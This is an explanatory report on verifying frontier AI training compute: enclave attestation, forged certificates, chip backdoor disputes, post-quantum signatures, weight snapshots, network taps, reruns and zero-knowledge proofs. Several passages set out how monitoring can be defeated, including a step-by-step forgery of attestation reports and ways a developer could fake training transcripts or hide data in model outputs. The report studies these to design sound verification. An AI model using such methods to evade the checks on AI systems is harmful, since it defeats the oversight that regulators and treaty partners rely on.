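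| Vendor, as certifier of keys | It certifies only keys held in genuine chips and keeps no copies of their secrets | Nobody can get a certificate for a fake enclave and use it to collect the key to the weights |
| Foundry | It made the approved design without changes | It added no circuit that leaks data or makes keys predictable |
| Firmware | The signed version isolates and measures programs as documented | No bug or hidden command opens protected memory |
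| Reviewed code | It counts everything the policy covers, and the approved hash comes from the source code that reviewers read | It releases the agreed answer and nothing else |

Both sides can read the monitoring code, but vendors keep their chip designs and much of their firmware secret. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem with using enclaves for AI governance is that the hardware is hard to audit.

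If the developer is also the vendor, as Google is when it trains on its own TPUs, a verifier that accepts the vendor's certificates is trusting the company it is supposed to check.

### How a certifier can forge a report

A verifier recognises a genuine chip by its certificate. Someone who controls the vendor's certification key can therefore invent a chip:

1. The forger generates a new pair of keys on an ordinary computer.
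2. The forger signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine accelerator.
3. When the verifier sends a nonce, the forger writes a report that contains the nonce, the hash of the approved monitoring program and any FLOP total.
4. The forger signs the report with the new private key.

Anyone who holds the vendor's certification key can forge an attestation report that passes every check, even though the program never ran and no accelerator took part. The forger can imitate any number of chips from anywhere, whereas a data centre's owner who extracts keys from chips has to attack them one at a time. The forger could be the vendor, a dishonest employee, a thief, or a government with legal power over the vendor.

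The same forgery puts the developer at risk, because a fake enclave could use it to get the key to the weights from the developer's key server.

This happened to websites in 2011, when an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified them, and issued hundreds of false certificates. One was for Google's sites, and someone used it to intercept the traffic of users in Iran. Google's own keys were safe, but browsers accepted the false certificate because they trusted DigiNotar.

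The verifier can limit the damage by keeping a register of each accelerator's public key. An invented chip then has no entry, and a second certificate for a registered chip contains the wrong key. The register should hold the key that identifies the chip, because the attestation key changes with the firmware. But even an inspector who reads the public key directly from the chip can't tell whether somebody at the factory kept a copy of the secret behind it. A chip that generates its own secret, as Graphcore's prototype does, removes this risk if its random-number generator is sound.

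### China's accusation against Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export controls. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip and submit supporting documents. It noted that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating and remotely disabling chips was mature.

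Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated this in a blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a backdoor would help hackers and hostile states. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access, in which researchers found security flaws.

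The regulator published no technical evidence, and the accusation may have been partly commercial, since China also wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But Nvidia had no practical way to disprove it, because outsiders would have had to examine the whole design and then confirm that the chips on sale matched it.

Nvidia's denial, even if true, would not be enough for a monitoring treaty. A company could sell chips with no remote access and still certify a key for a chip that does not exist. China would have to trust that neither Nvidia nor the American government would do this. The United States would have the same problem with reports signed by Huawei's accelerators in Chinese data centres.

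### Open designs for the root of trust

One response is to publish the design of the part that holds the keys. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit, launched OpenTitan in 2019 to develop an open-source security chip, and the Taiwanese company Nuvoton began making production chips in 2025. OpenTitan is a separate chip, like the one on Graphcore's board. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a circuit that vendors can build into their own processors and accelerators. It checks and measures firmware when the device starts and derives the keys that sign attestations.

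Because Caliptra's design is public, rival governments can all search it for flaws. Caliptra can also require two signatures on its firmware, one from the vendor and one from the chip's owner. A monitoring scheme could have the verifier provide the second signature, so that the vendor could not change the firmware alone.

But the open part is only a small fraction of an accelerator, so a hidden circuit elsewhere on the chip could still copy data or falsify a count. A published design also does not prove that the foundry followed it, and the vendor still decides which keys to certify.

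### Reproducible builds and public logs

Reviewers read source code, but the chip runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Compilers often add details such as the date or a folder name, so two people who compile the same source can get different hashes. A reproducible build removes these differences, so each party can check the attested hash for itself. Most packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, now build this way. Commercial enclave software may not, as an audit of WhatsApp's private AI service found.

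A vendor could also secretly give one customer a special version of its code. If verifiers accept only hashes from a public log, the vendor has to show that version to everyone. Gloria Z writes that a user's check of an attestation is meaningful only if companies selling private AI services provide such logs or another way for outsiders to audit their code.

Vendors could log chip certificates, as already happens with website certificates. Browser makers rely on the website logs, which make it hard for an attacker to use a stolen key unnoticed, according to Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition*. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, also says its systems for cancelling certificates protected users within three hours of the disclosure of an incident at the certificate company eMudhra. In a log of chip certificates, two entries for one accelerator would stand out. A forger could leave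 a forged certificate out of the log only if verifiers failed to check the log.

Neither method finds malicious code that reviewers overlook. In 2024 an engineer discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software used throughout Linux. Part of the backdoor was in the packages released for others to compile but not in the public code repository. People who compiled the same package could all have got the same compromised program. Rebuilding firmware also requires its source code, which few vendors publish.

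### Several signers for each key

A verifier could demand several certificates for each chip, for example from its own government, the developer's government and the vendor. A forger would then need all three certification keys. This requires no new cryptography, but representatives of each signer would have to witness the reading of the chip's public key.

Alternatively, the signers could share a single certification key, so that any two of the three have to cooperate. As a small example, suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The line

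y = 7 + 3x

has a randomly chosen slope of 3. At x = 1, 2 and 3, its values are 10, 2 and 5, and each signer receives one of them. A single value is consistent with every possible key, but two values fix the line. From 10 and 2, the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11, and the key is 10 − 3 = 7.

Practical schemes use far larger numbers, and the signers can create the key and use it without assembling it in one place. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for one such scheme, FROST, in 2024. Versions for post-quantum signatures, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, are less mature. The organisation that manages internet domain names has a simpler arrangement. It can use its main signing key only when at least three of seven volunteers attend.

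Shared certification prevents one signer from certifying chips that don't exist, but all the signers might still certify a real key that the factory had secretly copied. Signers could also refuse to cooperate, so a dispute between two governments might leave a data centre unable to register replacement chips.

### Identities from physical variation

A chip can also derive its key from random variations in manufacturing. When the power comes on, each cell in a common type of memory settles at 0 or 1. Tiny differences between transistors make most cells settle the same way every time, in a pattern that differs from chip to chip. Engineers call a circuit that uses such a pattern a physical unclonable function. The factory doesn't have to write a secret into the chip, and the key disappears when the power goes off.

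Some cells give the wrong value at some starts, so the chip must correct these errors. Suppose each cell is wrong 5% of the time and the chip sets each bit of a 256-bit key by majority vote of 15 cells. A bit would be wrong only if at least eight of its 15 cells were, which would happen about once in 5.5 million starts if the errors are independent. The key would have at least one wrong bit about once in 21,000 starts. If all 16,384 accelerators in the hypothetical run started together, on average just under one would fail and have to try again.

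Several companies sell chips that derive a secret key from tiny manufacturing differences, using what is called a physically unclonable function. Despite the name, researchers in Berlin reported in 2013 that they had cloned one, by reading the pattern from one microcontroller and using an ion beam to alter another's memory to match. Doing this to thousands of accelerators would be hard. A vendor could more easily design in a hidden circuit that reads the key and passes it on. Even with this method, someone has to certify that the public key belongs to an approved chip.

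### Components made jointly

If neither side trusts the other's equipment, they can build some together. Britain and Norway did this in a nuclear disarmament project that began in 2007. They developed a detector that could confirm a property of a warhead without revealing secret measurements to the inspector. They kept the electronics simple so that the inspector could check that the host had not rigged the result and the host could check that the device did not leak the measurements. The detector showed its answer as a red or green light.

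In AI monitoring, the machine that adds up the FLOP counts would be the easiest component to make this way. Adding 16,384 records a day takes very little computing power, so an old, simple processor would do. Many more countries can make those than can make accelerators. The two sides could build a batch, then randomly choose some to use and others to take apart. A jointly made network card or FlexHEG guarantee processor would be harder because it has to keep up with the accelerator's traffic.

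No such jointly produced component exists for AI training, as far as published work shows. A neutral manufacturer could replace joint production, but both sides would have to agree on one, and each might suspect the other of having infiltrated it. A joint adding machine would also get its counts from meters inside the vendor's chips, so its total would be wrong if those counts were false.

### Taking chips apart

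Tearing down randomly chosen chips can check the foundry's work. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this on four chips. One team altered the design files in 40 places so they no longer matched the finished chips. The other team removed the chips' layers, photographed the circuits with an electron microscope and compared the images with the files. It found 37 of the 40 changes, missing three on the most advanced chip, which used 28-nanometre technology. It also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million basic circuit elements.

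An H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made with a technology several generations newer, so the same work would be much slower and probably less reliable. Changes that leave the layout untouched are harder to see. Another group described in 2013 how a foundry could alter only the chemical treatment of some transistors and make a random-number generator predictable, which would let an attacker guess keys that the chip had created. Researchers later showed that an electron microscope can reveal such alterations.

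The number of chips inspectors would need to destroy depends on how the chips were altered. Tampering with the masks, the templates that print the circuits, affects every chip made from them, so inspectors could find it in a single sample if they recognised it. If someone had altered only 1% of the chips, inspectors would need the same 300 or so samples as for tampered servers. At $30,000 per accelerator, the samples would cost about $9 million in hardware alone.

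The inspectors also need the vendor's design files to compare with the chip, and the vendor may refuse to provide them. The comparison will not reveal a backdoor in the approved design, because the chip will match the files. Inspecting the chip also cannot show whether the factory copied its secret, since copying leaves no trace.

### Replacing the signature algorithm

Even if every supplier is honest, an attestation is only as reliable as its signature algorithm. Current Intel, AMD and Nvidia chips sign with elliptic curves. The public key Q is a point on the curve, obtained by adding a fixed point G to itself k times, and k is the private key:

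Q = k × G

Anyone can read the chip's public key, Q, in its certificate. Someone who could work out the private key, k, from Q could sign reports as that chip without touching the chip. Someone who worked out the vendor's private root key could certify any number of chips that don't exist. A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out these private keys, and in late 2026 the American government indicated that AI might also be weakening some cryptography.

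On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two American post-quantum standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers judged that the new attack in these papers falls far short of breaking either standard. The attack would need a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

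Two days later, the White House cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and CISA disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the algorithms. The NSA separately told operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA's warning that algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device’s operational lifetime". Devices bought without post-quantum protection might need costly replacement.

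Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed a faster transition the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Nvidia, Intel and AMD were not among them. On 3 December the American standards institute, NIST, said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement appears to cover only the published lattice research, not the undisclosed discoveries.

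The official statements support only the conclusion that buyers should avoid chips whose signature algorithms are neither post-quantum nor replaceable. None of this shows that anyone can forge an attestation today.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance does not describe any of the algorithms it tells operators to remove as weakened. Cryptographers outside government have inferred more. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected, but that the larger P-384 curve might do as a stopgap. Mozilla was not told what the discoveries were, but assumes that well-resourced states may now be able to break at least one widely used system. It does not believe P-384 is at immediate risk.

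Curve size matters here because the vendors chose different sizes. According to its published specifications, Intel uses the 256-bit curve P-256 for SGX and TDX attestations and the root certificate behind them, while AMD and Nvidia sign their reports with P-384. If Valsorda is right, Intel's attestations are the most exposed, but nobody has published an attack or an estimate of the resources one would need.

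A firmware update can change a chip's signing algorithm, because the chip's fused secret is only a random number from which new firmware could derive an ML-DSA key. But an update can't change the code that checks the first piece of firmware, because that code is in read-only memory. If someone broke the signature algorithm it uses, the chip would accept their firmware as the vendor's. Measured boot would still record a different hash for the false firmware, so the verifier could reject it.

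The verifier would also have to re-register all 16,384 chips of the hypothetical run before the old signature algorithm fails. A chip can sign its new public key with its old private key, and the verifier can then add the new key to its register. Once the old algorithm has failed, a forger could register their own key the same way. Daily records from before the failure would remain usable, because the verifier already holds log hashes that would reveal any later change to them.

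Post-quantum signatures take up more space. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes, while signatures from ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*, are 4,627 bytes. Signatures for the hypothetical run's roughly one million daily records would take 4.9 gigabytes instead of 100 megabytes, which is still easy to store. Fixed formats are a bigger problem, since AMD's attestation report reserves only 512 bytes for the signature.

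Both open designs have begun to add post-quantum signatures. Caliptra's second version includes a circuit for ML-DSA, and OpenTitan can check its firmware with a hash-based signature. In the simplest hash-based signature, the signer publishes the hashes of two random numbers, then reveals the first to sign a 0 or the second to sign a 1. Its security depends only on the hash function. That makes hash-based signatures a cautious choice for code that nobody can change later, especially since Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" over the long run in lattices, which ML-DSA relies on (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

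New purchases for American national security systems must use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto. Other federal agencies have until the end of 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems and until 2035 for the rest, MeriTalk reports, although NIST plans to issue a faster timetable. These deadlines do not apply to private companies' data centres. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new security hardware takes 3.7 to 7.9 years, so vendors that started in January 2027 would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

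## Methods that rely less on the chip

For verifiers that distrust an accelerator's signature, researchers have proposed checking saved copies of the weights, rerunning pieces of recorded work, and replacing the signature with a mathematical proof. These methods need less trust in the chip's maker, but most still depend on some trustworthy hardware outside the chip.

### Weight snapshots and training transcripts

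Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips keep fingerprints of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later ask which training run had produced them:

1. At random moments, the firmware briefly pauses the chip, copies its share of the weights to the developer's storage and keeps a hash of the copy. A developer who knew the moments in advance could swap in other weights.
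2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the full weights at regular intervals. It gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The developer names the transcript that explains each hash.
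5. On an isolated cluster that both sides trust, the developer loads the transcript. The cluster retrains a few of the intervals between saved copies, compares the results, and checks whether the run obeyed the rules.

In Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware logs whatever weights are in memory, so the log can expose a run that the developer never declared, which an enclave's report can't do. The scheme still relies on the chip to make the log, but Shavit assumes that a determined owner could defeat the firmware's protections and that inspectors would find the physical damage this caused.

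Shavit suggests an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days. At that rate, some chip among the hypothetical run's 16,384 would pause about every 53 seconds, and the others might have to wait for it. Each chip would have a 99% chance of logging a snapshot after the run passed the EU's threshold. If the developer owned 100,000 accelerators and kept the run secret, inspectors would need to examine about 13 random chips for a 90% chance of finding such a snapshot.

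Smaller runs take more inspections to catch because they use fewer chips. For a developer with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that 771 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. A run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would require 24,300 inspections a year. Both figures assume that the run continues to twice the limit, since a run that stops just above it leaves almost no incriminating snapshots.

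Nobody has solved the problem of fake transcripts. A developer could falsely claim that a snapshot shows the random weights at the start of a run, or present one long run as several short ones. To prevent this, the rules could require every run to start from weights that a known random-number generator produces. The developer could also commit to its data before training, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log. But committing to data in advance does not work for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training data during the run. Researchers have fooled earlier methods of this type, and a state might use more computation on a convincing fake than on the original run.

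Shavit also knew of no reliable way for firmware to distinguish training from other scientific computing, so some chips would have to be exempt from logging. Researchers have since tested workload classifiers, which might reduce the number of exemptions.

### Recording the traffic

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes moving the recording off the chip. Splitters on the data centre's fibre-optic cables send a copy of the light to devices called network taps. Each tap hashes the traffic in chunks without interpreting it and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer sees the same output and recalculates the hashes to check that the tap is not leaking anything else. The developer also keeps the traffic, or enough information to recreate it, and lists the jobs that the hashes belong to.

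Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The developer must bring the matching traffic into an isolated evaluation area inside the data centre. Computers there check that the traffic matches the hashes, rerun the job and compare the result with the recorded one. Only the verdict leaves the area. A developer that cannot produce the traffic fails the check.

For finished models, the taps could surround groups of a few hundred accelerators and record mainly the questions and answers that pass in and out. Training is harder to monitor because the whole cluster exchanges data at every step, so the taps would have to surround all of it or record its fast internal links. In the hypothetical run, the servers would send about 49 terabytes per step just to average their corrections to the weights, or 49 exabytes over a million steps. The developer could not realistically store that much,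 so it would have to recreate the traffic from saved weights.

Recording can also make hidden work less useful. If every byte that leaves the cluster has to follow from the declared work, a developer that secretly trains a model inside cannot easily get the result out. But the developer could still hide small amounts of data in ordinary answers, for example through the choice of words. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that checks on finished models would substantially slow secret training only if reruns cut the capacity for hidden messages below 0.01%, operators wiped memory every few minutes, or tests of computation or memory accounted for more than 95% of the computing. Its author knew of no prototype that met any of these conditions.

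### Who can run the check

The rerun needs the developer's weights, data and code in readable form. The verifier might copy them if the rerun takes place on its computer, and the developer could falsify the result if it takes place on the developer's. An enclave is one solution, since both sides could read the checking program and the enclave would release only a pass or a fail. The parties would again have to trust the chip's maker and keep the owner from extracting the signing key, but they would have to guard only the few machines that do the reruns, rather than thousands of training servers.

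*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes using at least three separate computers, supplied by the developer, the verifier and a third party, so that the parties don't all have to trust the same one. The computers receive the same data and run the same check in isolation, and an answer is released only if they agree. The verifier relies on its own machine for a correct result, while the developer monitors everything that comes out. A machine built to leak data could still do so one bit at a time by causing disagreements, so the parties would limit how many unexplained disagreements they allow.

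Each party's trusted computer can be small and simple because an ordinary accelerator can do the heavy arithmetic. The trusted computer sends the accelerator the inputs but not the developer's claimed result, so a compromised accelerator doesn't have the answer it would need to fake. The trusted computer then compares the accelerator's output with the claimed result itself.

### Rounding differences

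Even when nobody cheats, two reruns can give slightly different results, because chips round after each addition and the order of the additions therefore affects the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Reordering the sum as (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An accelerator adds thousands of numbers for each result, in an order that depends on the chip model, the software and how many inputs it processes together. During training, small differences carry over from each step to the next and grow.

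Comparing hashes would therefore reject honest work. The checking computer must either compare the numbers themselves and allow a small gap, or reproduce the original rounding exactly. Shavit describes a test that allows a gap:

‖W − W′‖ < ε

W is the set of weights the developer saved at the end of an interval, W′ is the set the rerun produced, and ε is the largest distance between them that rounding alone should cause. Setting ε too large lets a cheater hide small changes within it, while setting it too small makes honest developers fail the check.

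*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* favours exact reruns. The developer would record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many inputs they processed together. Another type of chip could then imitate the original order of additions. This has worked for a finished model with 4 billion parameters. A commenter objected that a single unpredictable component in the training software would break an exact rerun, and that requiring exactness everywhere would drive developers to unmonitored hardware. The design's author replied that software normally gives identical results under fixed conditions, at least for inference. The commenter accepted this for inference but maintained that training is harder. Another reply in the discussion calls inference and training verification "different beasts", and suggests starting with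 inference and auditing finished models until training verification is ready.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang measured how much exact repeatability slows training. For a 7-billion-parameter model on a server with eight H100s, the slowdown was 1.6% to 8.2%, and it was largest for the longest texts. The chips in this test divided the training examples among themselves. Large models also need chips to share the work within each layer, and the repeatable settings cut communication speed by 64% to 89% for large messages sent for this purpose. The researchers propose new software to avoid this loss but have not built it.

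### How many pieces to check

The formula for sampling tampered servers also applies to recorded work. If a share f of the pieces is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose the developer of the hypothetical run falsified 1% of its million steps. As with the servers, 300 checks would give the verifier a 95% chance of catching the developer. Those 300 steps are 0.03% of the run, and rerunning them would take about $15,000 of chip time. If the developer falsified 0.1% of the steps, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of steps falsified and hardly at all on the length of the run.

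The formula assumes that the developer commits to its records before the verifier chooses which pieces to check, and that every false piece fails its check. If a rerun exposed only half of the false pieces, 300 checks would catch the developer 78% of the time.

Checking can take much more computation if the developer doesn't keep the weights from every step. To rerun a step, the computer needs the weights from just before it, but keeping an 800-gigabyte copy for each of a million steps would take 800 petabytes. If the developer saved a copy every 1,000 steps, the computer would have to repeat about 500 steps on average to reach the chosen one, and the 300 checks would repeat up to 15% of the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest keeping the weights from the most recent 100 steps, which would take about 80 terabytes. In the hypothetical run, the verifier would then have to ask for a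 step within about nine minutes after it runs.

A false FLOP total is easier to catch than a small change to the data. If the developer trained a larger model than it declared, almost every step it reported would be false, so checking one of them would probably reveal this. If it trained for more steps than it declared, the taps would have recorded the extra traffic.

A failed check can result from a chip error rather than cheating. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite estimates that a chip produces an undetected wrong result once in every 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Over 25 million chip-hours, that is 250 to 2,500 errors. A dishonest developer could blame such an error for a step it had falsified, and a verifier that treated every error as cheating would soon accuse an honest developer. The two sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks.

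### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer run the check on its own machines without anyone else needing to trust those machines. The developer commits to the weights, expresses the computation as a long list of equations, and produces a proof that the committed weights satisfy them. The verifier checks the proof with random tests that a false proof would almost certainly fail. The verifier learns nothing else about the weights, and a stolen chip key would not help anyone forge the proof.

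In November 2026, Anthropic released the code of FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It works with Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model that has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, one H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on a computer with 24 processor threads.

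Per GPU, the overhead was about 72 times the compute needed to run the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At 72 times, a company that proved one randomly chosen request in a thousand would need about 7% more compute. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on another method that happens to share the Meta model's name, also reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds on an H100 to prove one new token after a 1,024-token prompt.

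The FlashProve team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical reasoning, to verify the protocol behind the proofs. Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the working code match exactly, so somebody still has to compare them. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes an extension that also covers a model's random choice of words. Song, an independent researcher, reports the results without outside confirmation and has not proved part of the argument for secrecy.

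These systems prove only inference. Each training step also includes a backward pass and a weight update, and the hypothetical run has a million steps. Even if the factor of 72 applied to training, proving the whole $50 million run would cost $3.6 billion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues that the factor for training is about 500,000.

### A proposal for proofs of training

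In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed making such proofs affordable by combining them with random sampling:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its training specification, data and starting weights, along with a limit on the total FLOP.
2. During training, the accelerators hash six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step. A network tap, or a network card with its own attestation, separately hashes the traffic between servers.
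3. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor chooses steps and individual numbers to check.
4. The developer reruns the chosen work on its own hardware and proves that the numbers match the hashes and follow from the specification, including the chip's rounding.
5. Each proof also updates a running FLOP total and fails if the total exceeds the published limit.

The auditor would see the proofs and hashes but not the model, although it could work out the model's number of layers and approximate size. The same sampling formula applies within each step. If 1% of the numbers in one set were wrong, 4,605 random checks would miss all of them with a probability of about 10^−20.

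The researchers estimate the developer's total overhead at 2% to 10%, or $1–5 million for the hypothetical run. Most of this is the cost of exact repeatability, which they measured only on the 7-billion-parameter model. The proving times are also estimates. For a model with 405 billion parameters, proving one whole step would take about seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost $14,000, so the auditor would usually ask for proofs of much smaller pieces. Checking only a compute threshold would cost an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

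The researchers also estimate that a proof of concept ready for deployment would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029. That timeline depends on solving 13 open problems. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use, and the researchers say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The design does not cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models that use only some of their weights for each token. It also needs outside evidence of the traffic, since a developer could otherwise invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

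### What human inspectors can contribute

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Inspectors can count machines, trace cables, examine seals and interview staff. They can also read code and training records, but this reveals secrets the developer wants to protect. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists human-led audits alongside software, hardware and protection for whistleblowers, and notes that audits need some access and trust. An employee who knows about a secret run could reveal it even if every technical check missed it.

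### Enclaves or outside recording

| | Enclaves | Recomputation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | The agreed answer and details of the chips | Hashes, the timing of traffic, and a pass or fail | A proof, hashes and the model's approximate size | Whatever the developer lets inspectors see |
| Whom one must trust | The chip's maker and whoever guards the servers | One's own checking computer and the people guarding the taps | The mathematics, the checking program and, for training, the network tap | The inspectors, and the staff who answer their questions |
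| Cost | Unmeasured for frontier training | Taps, guards, reruns and slower training | About 72 times per GPU for inference; an estimated 2–10% for sampled training | Staff time and interruptions to work |
| Readiness | On sale, but without a trusted FLOP meter | Prototypes for inference; not ready for training | A prototype for inference; only a design for training | Available now |
| Does it catch hidden computation? | No | Only if it produces traffic that a tap records | No, apart from traffic that a tap records | Sometimes, if inspectors can search the site |

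For a domestic regulator, enclaves are the practical choice in the near term. Data centres already own accelerators with enclaves, and commercial customers pay for the technology's development. An enclave can count operations during the run, so the developer doesn't have to make its training exactly repeatable or store its traffic. A regulator that trusts the vendor, and can fine a company or search its offices, may accept some risk of a forged report. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that confidential computing can already support credible claims about low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, concludes that current versions are typically unsuitable for training the largest models.

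Outside recording is in principle safer between rival states, because the state that owns the data centre can attack the chips and the other state may control the company that certified them. Taps and separate checking computers let each side rely on processors it made itself, and the shared parts, such as optical splitters, are simple enough for both to inspect. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* recommends that researchers largely give up on designing complex chips that two rivals could both trust. It notes that nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. *AViD Workshop 2026* judges that attestations from inside a hostile state's data centre are probably insufficient on their own, and that outside measurements are harder to manipulate in some ways.

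This safety depends on a system that nobody has built in full. The system is meant to be installed in weeks or months with existing components, but it also needs continuous guarding, shielding against hidden radio signals, and training that can be rerun exactly. States that wanted an agreement sooner could combine the methods, using taps to record the work and a few closely guarded enclaves to rerun samples of it. A forged enclave report could then hide a mismatch in a sample, but it could not change the hashes the verifier already held, and the verifier could demand another rerun on different machines.

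## Where such monitoring might be adopted

How much proof a verifier needs depends partly on what it can do about a false report. A regulator can fine a domestic company or search its offices, and a state that exports chips can refuse to sell more. A rival state can do little except leave the agreement, perhaps after the other side has already trained its model.

| | Regulator and domestic companies | Exporting state and chips abroad | Rival states |
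|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier asks | Did the developer report its training truthfully? | Is each chip where its licence allows? | Has the other side trained a model above the agreed limit? |
| Error it can accept | Fairly large, since it also has fines, audits and witnesses | Some missing chips, if smuggling stays small | Very small, since one hidden run could decide the matter |
| What exists in December 2026 | Figures from the developers | A vendor's monitoring service, which some foreign cloud companies will have to use | Talks |

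### Domestic companies

European and American laws rely on the developer's own figures, and bills before Congress would add more such reports. Fist, Khan and colleagues describe two of these bills in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on internal models with a demonstrated ability to automate AI research.

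Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more demanding system, which would slow AI without limiting any single run. A company would move computing power away from work that makes models more capable. In their example, the share spent on that work falls from 66% to 20%, and the share spent serving customers rises from about a fifth to 51%. The reporting would work like this:

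1. The company logs the chip-hours of every workload, the code and data behind its research jobs, and whether answers written for customers later fed into training.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the work into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities", partly with AI and partly by hand.
3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the "non-capabilities" group.
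4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even during a slowdown.

If an error of that size means six percentage points of a company's compute, an auditor in their example could still easily tell 20% from 66%, but the error would matter a great deal for a training threshold. In a company with 100,000 accelerators like those in the hypothetical run, 6% is 6,000 chips, which at 40% utilisation would perform 10^25 FLOP in 48 days.

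Enclaves could sign the chip-hours in the first step, so that the company could not edit or delete entries later. They would not help much with the second step, because whether an experiment makes models more capable depends on a judgement about its purpose. They also would not reveal computing power that the company rented elsewhere and left out of the log. Dean and Larsen highlight both problems because they can arise without anyone lying. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats the choice of which activities to count as a central difficulty for compute rules generally, and proposes seven principles meant to make the count harder to game.

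The Institute for Progress, which published the full report by Fist and Khan's team, suggests a similar reallocation, but only if automated AI research passes a risk threshold set in advance.

### Chips sold abroad

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the service for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out computing power on its chips) outside the United States. They would use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that it is not yet known when the requirement starts or which chip generations it covers. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US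 technological leadership are core priorities* adds that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

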